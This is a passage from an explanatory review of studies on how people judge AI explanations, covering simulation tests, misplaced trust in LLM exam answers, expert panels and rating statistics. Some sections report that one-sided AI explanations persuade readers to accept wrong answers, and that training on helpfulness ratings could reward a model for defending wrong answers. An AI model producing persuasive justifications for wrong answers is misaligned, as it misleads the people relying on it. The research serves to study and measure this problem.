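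The abstract curves in the heatmap study served a similar purpose, since nobody has prior knowledge of them. But unlike Hase and Bansal, Baer's team didn't measure how well people did without explanations, so the study can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or drew attention away from the right place.

### How accuracy changed

| Correctness of heatmap | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the rule correctly |
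|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. The team had decided beforehand that a fall of 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, would matter. The interval includes both a fall of that size and no fall at all.

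People's accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which further errors in the explanation make little difference, but a simpler reading is that accuracy had almost reached chance. At 70%, people were only 0.044 above chance, so a further fall of 0.10 would have put them below it. A steady decline that stops at chance would look much the same as a threshold.

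The averages also don't show a split among the 51 people who had perfect explanations. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do only about 6 times in 1,000. Many of the others scored near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

It is unclear why fully correct heatmaps failed to help so many people. Some may not have understood the format. When the team asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants, including 6 with fully correct heatmaps, described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

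Less correct heatmaps may also have mainly made the rule harder to learn. People practised and took the test with heatmaps of the same quality. Someone who already knew to look for a bump might manage well with a highlight that covers 70% of it. Training everyone on perfect heatmaps and then testing some people on shifted ones would help settle this.

### Feeling that one understands

After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has had only limited validation. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. Agreement was still 40% when heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct.

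That is about 38 of the 98 people in the two lowest groups, whose average accuracy was barely better than guessing. During practice, they had also seen the AI's answers and had been wrong about half the time. The taxpayer never gets feedback like this, so she has even less reason to doubt that she understands.

The ratings did depend somewhat on correctness. The drop from 59% to 37% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 41 percentage points. A tax office that compared two systems using several hundred people per system would probably detect a difference this large. But if it had only the worse system, it would find that 37% of people felt they understood, and couldn't tell from this figure that almost nobody could predict what the system would do.

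### High consistency without criterion validity

The five items correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, which implies a very high Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 to 0.96. But no item's correlation with accuracy, averaged across the groups, was above 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% shared variation.

If the items are meant to measure whether people understand the AI, prediction accuracy is a reasonable criterion, and the ratings have little criterion validity. Alpha can't be used to detect this, because a general impression that affects all the items is enough to make it high.

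The items correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with perfect heatmaps, but most correlations were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are fully correct.

A simpler explanation for the two lowest groups is that most of the differences in accuracy between people were luck, which no rating could be expected to track. Pure guessing on 20 curves produces a standard deviation of about 0.11, and these groups had standard deviations of 0.131 and 0.125. The 85% group is better evidence because its standard deviation was 0.179, so people differed in how well they could predict the AI, but most of their ratings didn't reflect this.

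This remains tentative because each group had only 51 people. By a rough calculation, the difference between a correlation of 0.43 in one group and zero in another has a p-value of about 0.02. For a correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.43, the p-value is about 0.16. The team had not planned these analyses in advance and presents them as exploratory.

If the finding holds up, evaluators would need to know that the explanations were correct before they could treat people's ratings as a sign of understanding. Evaluators without a ground truth may have been hoping to use the ratings to judge correctness.

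### Predicting the AI without knowing its rule

Prediction accuracy is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people with perfect heatmaps who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, only 12 could say that the AI looked for local peaks or troughs. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern.

These people may have learned to associate a shape under the highlight with a class without working out the rule. They may also have known the rule but expressed it badly. Coding short answers about abstract curves is also somewhat unreliable. Two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.745.

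The mismatch also occurred in the other direction. In the 85% group, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Knowing the rule doesn't help much if the highlight is slightly off and the curve has other bumps nearby.

Someone who agrees that she understands the AI may mean that she could state its rule, in which case accuracy is the wrong criterion for judging her answer. The team compared ratings only with accuracy, but its published data would also allow a comparison with the stated rules.

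### The illusion of explanatory depth

Long before this study, psychologists had found that people can understand things less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

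Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders and saw loan requests with a predicted risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each detail, such as the applicant's credit history, had raised or lowered the prediction. In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at five points:

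| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output for new cases | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

They answered an average of 2.66 of the 8 test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Taking the test barely changed their self-ratings, but seeing their results lowered the average to below where it had been before anyone saw an explanation.

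In a second study, 40 people did the tasks with a moderator present. Their average rating fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write down how the AI works. They also spent longer writing, an average of 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7 online. Trying to explain something seems to expose gaps in understanding only if people put some effort into it.

Part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. A poor score on a hard test might similarly make people modest about everything, so a lower rating after such a test is not necessarily accurate.

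For a tax office, the timing of a survey matters. Most surveys appear right after the message, when people have read the explanation but haven't yet had to use it.

### Do real models give the same result?

The heatmap study used one format, one simple rule and no real model, so the mismatch it found between ratings and performance may not occur elsewhere. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on trained models that classified film reviews and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 students, who rated on a seven-point scale whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

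Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve predictions. The study found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. This range is too wide to rule out a useful relationship, since 5 points per step would add up to a large difference over the whole scale.

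A larger study used game-playing agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman and rewarded each for one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each agent's assigned goal served as the ground truth for a real trained model, although the agents sometimes pursued their goals clumsily. One hundred people saw four types of explanation and tried to identify the agent's goal, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

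| Type of explanation | Goals identified correctly | Rated ease of identifying the goal (1 to 5) | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Image with influential areas highlighted | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were little better than guesses. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings. Confidence was also misleading. Of the 48 answers people felt very confident about after reading an action description, only 20.8% were correct.

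However, the forecast's second place depends mostly on one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life received negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. They identified it 50.5% of the time and were close to chance on the other three goals. Towers and colleagues also asked each person only four questions per type of explanation, so individual scores were very noisy, which would weaken any correlation with ratings. The comparison between types is more convincing because each percentage is based on 400 answers.

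Other researchers have applied simulation tests to written explanations, which are closer to the taxpayer's message. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" People predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, though the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the question.

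*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a second model instead of people to make such predictions, and found that explanations improved the predictions for every model it evaluated. It treats this improvement as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional highlighter.

### Prediction and real decisions

Forward simulation, in which people predict a system's output, also differs from what most people do with explanations. A clerk at the tax office can already see on the screen that the software held a return, and needs to decide whether it was right to do so.

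*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks. A simulated AI judged whether photographed meals contained more than a certain amount of fat. Its explanations were either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the meals themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw explanations.

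In the prediction task, accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation, and 62% of people said they would prefer the AI that showed photos. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people reached the right answer 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with photos.

Neither the preferences in the decision task nor accuracy in the prediction task showed which explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks force people to study an explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. They repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results. A tax office that wants its clerks to notice wrongly held returns should therefore include such returns in its test.

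## The exam-problem study: explanations that persuade readers of wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. They asked people to judge the AI's answers to hard science problems, with different kinds of written explanation. They made half of the answers wrong so that they could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

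### People who could follow but not check

The problems came from a highly competitive entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working (a reasoning trace) before it answers, had attempted them all. Each participant saw eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

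Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Someone who can solve it doesn't need the explanation, and someone who knows no science finds all explanations equally hard to follow. The taxpayer is similarly able to follow an explanation but not to work out the answer alone.

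The selection mostly worked. In the group that saw only the answers, people who said they couldn't solve a problem, or would need more time, judged 47% of answers correctly, no better than guessing. But about 18% of the answer-only group's judgements came from people who said they knew the answer immediately, and 80% of those judgements were correct.

The team randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

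- **Answer only** gave no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace** added R1's full working.
- **Summary** added a short version of the trace by another model.
- **One-sided explanation** added up to 250 words on why the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided explanation** added reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two kinds of explanation from the question and R1's answer. For the one-sided version, V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A model free to point out the mistake might have written less misleading explanations.

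### Two ways to count misplaced trust

The main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

It is based on people's decisions, unlike the trust ratings that served as a covariate in the business-process and tax-refund studies. A second measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept:

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers shown

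When half of the answers are wrong, the second measure follows from recall (the share of right answers that people accept) and accuracy (the share of all judgements that are correct):

acceptance of wrong answers = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the one-sided explanations, this gives 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583, or about 58%. The same calculation gives 53% for answer only and 47% for two-sided explanations. The paper also reports these rates directly, with small differences:

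| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's introduction, where Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

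Compared with no explanation, one-sided explanations look better on false trust but worse on acceptance of wrong answers. Suppose people judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers. When they see only the answer, they accept about 60 right and 54 wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, these numbers rise to 74 and 58. People accept more wrong answers, but false trust falls because wrong answers make up a smaller share of all the answers they accept.

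False trust is the share of wrong messages among those that people believe. If a tax office wants to know how many people whose returns were wrongly held would fail to object, it needs to measure the acceptance of wrong answers instead.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and readers had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust with one-sided explanations would have been about 8% instead of 43.9%, even though readers would still have accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Comparing false trust across studies therefore makes little sense unless the AI was about equally accurate in each.

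Going by the paper's percentages, people accepted 110 of 192 answers both with two-sided explanations and with no explanation, but 65 of the accepted answers were right with two-sided explanations, compared with 58 with none. This suggests that two-sided explanations didn't simply make people more suspicious. One-sided explanations and traces raised overall acceptance from about 57% to about 65%. Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation, but their table shows that summaries did too, by smaller margins.

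### How much 25 people per condition can show

People accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers when shown two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 when shown only the answer. The intervals below are recalculated from counts like these, as if every judgement were independent.

| Comparison of wrong answers accepted | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided minus answer only | 3.8 | −10 to 18 |
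| Two-sided minus answer only | −7.3 | −21 to 7 |
| One-sided minus two-sided | 11.1 | −3 to 25 |

All three intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish that a one-sided explanation makes people accept more wrong answers than no explanation does.

The paper's strongest result is that the estimated odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with one-sided than with two-sided explanations (p = 0.017). This comes from a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. The raw counts give a p-value of about 0.12. The regression's margin of error is also about a fifth narrower than it would be if all judgements were treated as independent, which is odd because allowing for several judgements by the same person normally widens it. The true p-value is probably higher than 0.017.

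The study would have needed about 80 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference. Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, so half of the data on wrong answers seems to come from two questions. One unusually convincing explanation could therefore have shifted the results, even with more people.

### What a "helpful" rating went with

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces.

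Judging the explanations by faithfulness would suggest nearly the reverse order. V3 had no access to R1's working, so it could not base its one-sided explanations on how R1 had reached the answer. The trace at least contains text that R1 produced while working towards the answer, although traces can also misrepresent what a model computes.

The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct how the ratings related to right and wrong answers:

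| Explanation | Rated helpful when answer was right | Rated helpful when answer was wrong | Wrong answers accepted if rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted if rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary | 66% | 62% | 71% | 18% |
| One-sided | 84% | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Two-sided | 76% | 69% | 45% | 50% |

Readers who rated a trace or summary helpful mostly accepted the answer, whether or not it was right. This link was much weaker for one-sided explanations, and there was no sign of it for two-sided explanations of wrong answers. Readers may find a two-sided explanation helpful because it persuades them that the answer is wrong.

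The ratings don't show that readers accepted answers because the explanations were helpful. Readers gave the ratings after deciding, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the working behind it. But whether helpfulness led to acceptance or acceptance raised the rating, the rating partly measures whether the reader was persuaded.

Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A tax office that used them to choose a format would pick one-sided explanations, the format with which readers most often accepted wrong answers.

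Helpfulness ratings might work even worse as a training signal. Suppose a developer rewards a model with one point whenever a reader calls its explanation helpful. At the rates above, one-sided explanations would average 0.84 points when defending a right answer and 0.82 when defending a wrong one, so the model would have almost no incentive to avoid defending wrong answers. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has already made models' explanations too persuasive, though they didn't train any model to test this.

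### Persuasion doesn't need persuasive language

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of explanations in a larger experiment. Their 320 participants judged whether students would pass a class or whether people earned above a certain income. Some saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

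People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive style, which included exaggerated and manipulative language, had no clear effect, perhaps because readers found it off-putting. Removing exaggerated language from an explanation therefore may not remove its persuasive effect. The experiment found no improvement in accuracy with any style. In an exploratory analysis, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often with an explanation, and in some conditions the increase was at least as large for wrong ones.

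Ratings can also rise without any sign of persuasion. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants found an AI fact-checker's explanations more helpful than having none, but how much they relied on its verdicts didn't differ significantly. Nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) valued explanations but didn't accept significantly more recommendations with them. However, eye tracking showed that when they had explanations, they spent less time looking at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Persuasiveness thus seems to contribute to perceived quality by an amount that depends on the task.

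### When readers can tell

In some studies, readers do rate wrong statements lower. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten statements by a chatbot that had analysed visits to an online shop. Four statements contained errors. For example, one put the number of sessions from the United States at over 2,000 times the number from Colombia, when the data showed 1,844 times. Participants rated accuracy from −3 to 3.

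| Shown with the statement | Correct statements | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations to the steps and results of the analysis | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Citations made incorrect statements look much less accurate, but the interface also marked each error in red, both in the statement and in the cited results. The researchers had planted the errors, so the marks were always right. Participants may have taken red to mean "wrong" without comparing the statement with the cited results. A group that saw citations without the marks would have shown how much of the effect came from the citations themselves.

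The code condition is better evidence that readers can find errors on their own. Participants rated incorrect statements 2.4 points lower than correct ones, even though nothing was marked and 16 of the 30 were beginners at coding or had never done it. The output often contained the number they needed, so they only had to compare it with the statement. They still missed many errors, since their average rating for incorrect statements was 0.03, which is neutral.

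The chatbot also seemed less reliable when its errors were easier to notice. Participants who saw citations rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 among those who saw code (p = 0.014), although it had made the same errors in both conditions. A company that used this rating to choose between the two interfaces would pick the code interface, which left more errors unnoticed.

Whether people can check an explanation also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language models' explanations on logic questions from the US law school admission test and on visual puzzles. The AI was right on 60% of the items.

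On the logic questions, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they had an explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. They also rated these explanations higher than ones written by experts, so here the explanations people preferred were also useful. On the visual puzzles, people with explanations corrected only 16.2% of errors, yet they rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5, close to the 4.40 for the logic questions.

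These results are tentative because each condition had only 20 people and the two tasks used different models. A likely reason for the difference is that a logic question states its premises in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Matching a verbal description to a pattern of shapes is harder. The exam problems also contained everything needed to check the answer, but few of the participants could check the calculus.

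A message that the office has no income statement for March is easier for the taxpayer to check than one that her return "requires manual review", because she can look for the confirmation she received when she uploaded it. A two-sided message could add that the software sometimes fails to read scanned documents, so she would know what to look for.

### What readers go by when they cannot check

Readers who can't check an explanation have to judge it by other features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players working with AI teammates, and measured 57 features of the AI's explanations. The best predictors of a correct answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Players' choices were associated with surface features, such as quotations and word overlap with the question.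 Only one feature, grounding in specific evidence from the question, was among the top six for both correct answers and players' choices.

This is a correlation, and explanations weren't the main influence on these players. When they revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AIs as the reason in 54.8% of cases and an explanation in only 4.4%. But the correlation suggests that ratings can track correctness when the features readers notice happen to correlate with correctness.

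Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, provide further evidence from reasoning traces. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces for medical calculations, such as a patient's risk score. The team compared these ratings with how the traces affected other language models that read them. They measured accuracy, which was how often those models gave the right answer, and consistency, which was how often the models gave the same answer as one another, whether or not that answer was right.

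Ratings followed consistency more closely than accuracy. But the study compared only four ways of producing a trace, and their average accuracy ranged from about 38% to 40%. With so little variation in accuracy, the study can't show that people prefer consistency to truth.

The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that average clarity ratings differed by up to 1.6 points on a five-point scale between traces that led other models to the right answer about equally often. Pal and colleagues asked participants for ratings instead of giving them a task because the participants often lacked the expertise to do the calculations.

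## The human-rights court study: what a panel of experts adds

The readers in the exam-problem study could follow an explanation but not check it. A clerk at the tax office can also check the message against the case file. She may see that the March statement did arrive, so the reason given is false, and that the message leaves out an unpaid penalty that is holding up the refund. The taxpayer is especially unlikely to spot an omission, because nothing in the text points to it.

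Experts also seem harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which AI explanations of diagnoses raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

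### Passages that explain a predicted violation

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studies a language model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. Before anyone rated an explanation, legal knowledge helped show that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in an earlier dataset for this task really were non-violations. In most of the others, the court had declared the application inadmissible and never decided whether there was a violation.

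The team tested two techniques, MaRC and ISR, that explain a prediction by extracting passages from the case. It chose ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing the outcome, and picked out the passages that supported it. Expert B then assessed 30 sets of passages, one from each technique and one from Expert A for every case, without seeing the rest of the text. There were two yes-or-no criteria:

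- **Support** means that the passages, taken together, support the finding of a violation.
- **Sufficiency** means that they contain more or less everything needed to conclude that a violation occurred.

Nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets failed both criteria. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". Expert B wrote of one set, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." Expert A mostly chose whole paragraphs, and Expert B found these selections far more sufficient, although they contained less text in total than MaRC's. However, Expert B could probably tell which passages a person had chosen, because those chosen by the software were in lower case and often broke off mid-sentence.

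A failed set could mean that the model relied on poor legal grounds, or only that the technique cut the passages badly. Expert B noted that some highlights stopped just short of a critical term. Extending every highlight to the full sentence before showing it to the expert would help separate the two problems.

### Where the automatic measures differ from the expert

The team also measured faithfulness automatically. Sufficiency in this sense asks how much of the model's confidence remains when it sees only the extracted passages:

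sufficiency = 1 − (confidence with full text − confidence with passages only)

If the model becomes more confident with the passages alone, the difference counts as zero. The team then rescales the result so that a blank text scores 0. Suppose the model is 90% confident with the full text, 75% with the passages and 50% with a blank text. The passages score 0.85 and the blank text 0.60, so the rescaled score is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A second measure, comprehensiveness, is based on how far confidence falls when the passages are removed.

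| Measure | Random choice of passages | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Automatic comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Prediction score from passages only (0.77 with full text) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sets that failed both of the expert's criteria | Not rated | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts despite strong faithfulness scores. But only MaRC scored well on both measures, and it selects passages by optimising for nearly the same two properties. When the model predicted outcomes from the passages alone, neither MaRC nor ISR did much better than a random choice. ISR did better than MaRC in another test, in which the team removed the highlighted words and retrained the model.

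The model may therefore have relied on poor grounds, or the techniques may have failed to find its grounds. Expert B's verdict can't settle which is true, because it shows only that the passages would not convince a lawyer. The study also included only cases with a violation, so it doesn't show whether an expert would reject passages that support a wrong prediction.

### Language models compared with one expert

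Expert assessment cost the team thousands of euros, so the team also tested whether three open language models could replace Expert B. The table shows each model's agreement with the expert as Cohen's kappa with 95% intervals. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. In one condition, the team first gave the models four of the expert's assessments as examples.

| Model and criterion | Without examples | With examples |
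|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, sufficiency | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, sufficiency | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) |
| Gemma 2 27B, sufficiency | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, support | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, support | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma 2 27B, support | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

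Values from 0.2 to 0.4 are commonly considered fair agreement. Llama's best result is at the top of that range, but its interval runs from almost no agreement to substantial agreement. Examples seemed to improve Gemma's results and worsen Llama's, but with 30 documents either change could be due to chance.

The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. When the team polished the wording of the expert's example comments, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with Expert B. Agreement between the two models was therefore a poor guide to how well they matched the expert.

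No second lawyer rated the same 30 sets, so it is also unknown how well a human replacement would have done. Llama's kappa of 0.40 would be respectable if two lawyers typically reach only 0.45 on these questions, but poor if they reach 0.80.

### How to run a panel

One person gave the verdicts on the 30 sets, although the paper's title refers to legal experts in the plural. Several experts contributed to the preparation, which is a good model for the first steps of a panel.

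A panel needs a written rubric that defines each criterion and each score. Four legal experts developed this study's rubric. They labelled three cases independently, met to discuss their disagreements and revised the rubric, then repeated this in three more rounds of four, two and three cases. Among other things, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Without such training cases, two clerks might apply different standards and discover it only at the end.

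The experts should then rate the explanations without knowing which system wrote each one or how the other experts rated it. Showing the explanations in random order also helps, because a mediocre explanation looks better after a terrible one.

Measuring agreement requires everyone to rate at least some of the same explanations. Suppose a tax office wants three clerks to check 200 messages. If all three rate 40 and divide the other 160 among themselves, they need 280 ratings instead of 600. At ten minutes per rating, that takes about 47 hours instead of 100.

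The office should calculate agreement from the original ratings, before any discussion. The choice of statistic matters when one answer is rare. During their training, the four legal experts judged individual passages, and the majority marked only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages as supportive. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of raters, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. But if each expert used the label about as often as the majority did, the average pair agreed on roughly 96% of passages in both cases. Alpha is lower for ISR mainly because supportive passages were rarer. The team later dropped this criterion, and it does not report how well the experts agreed on the two criteria that Expert B used.

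A statistic can also make agreement look better than it is for the purpose at hand. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) asked 15 health professionals whether each of the same ten AI explanations contained anything unsafe or misleading, and 87.3% of their answers were no. Lamb reports substantial agreement (Gwet's AC1 = 0.72), but this coefficient stays high when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

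These figures imply that two reviewers gave the same answer about 78% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if each flagged 13% of the explanations at random. A kappa-type coefficient would be about 0.02. The reviewers agreed that most explanations were safe, but hardly at all on which ones weren't. An office that uses a panel to find its bad messages needs reviewers to agree on which ones are bad.

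The clerks discuss their scores last. If one clerk overlooked a document, the others can point it out and she can correct her score. If they still disagree, a senior clerk can decide, but the office should keep the original scores. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the clerks agreed from the start or the most confident one persuaded the others.

### More experts or different experts

As with lay readers, adding experts reduces random error but not a bias they all share, whereas adding a different kind of expert can reduce both. Suppose individual clerks' scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and an outdated manual leads everyone in the office to score a certain kind of message 0.8 points too high. The typical error of the average of n clerks (the root mean square) is then

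√(0.8² + 1.2²/n)

| Clerks from the same office | Random error of the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Going from one clerk to four helps a lot, but adding five more helps little. Replacing one of the four with a clerk who learned from the current manual lowers the average bias to 0.6 and the total error to 0.85. This mixed panel of four does slightly better than nine clerks from the same office.

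A real panel may have shared a bias of this kind. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists largely agreed that an AI's answer was better than a person's. They gave the AI's answer a median rating of 5 for comprehensiveness and the person's answer a 2. But the AI's answer was about 290 words long and the person's about 55, so all three may have been responding partly to length.

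### When physicians and lay readers rate the same answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with lay readers. The team collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on five-point scales, in random order and without knowing which model had written each one.

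The physicians saw clear differences between the models. For example, they gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy and 4.19 for completeness, compared with 3.65 and 3.24 for Claude. The lay readers gave all three models similarly favourable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete.

This fits the idea that experts notice faults that other readers miss, but the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether the advice was actionable. The models may have differed more in completeness than in readability. The team also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness score. The comparison would be stronger if both groups had answered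 at least some of the same questions.

The physicians' ratings were also less consistent than one might expect of a panel. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, was 0.49 for the average of the five physicians and 0.50 for the average of the ten laypeople. The reliability of an average depends on the reliability r of a single rater and the number of raters k:

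reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.16 for the physicians, compared with 0.09 for the laypeople. It would still take about 21 physicians to reach a reliability of 0.80.

### Disagreement and different standards

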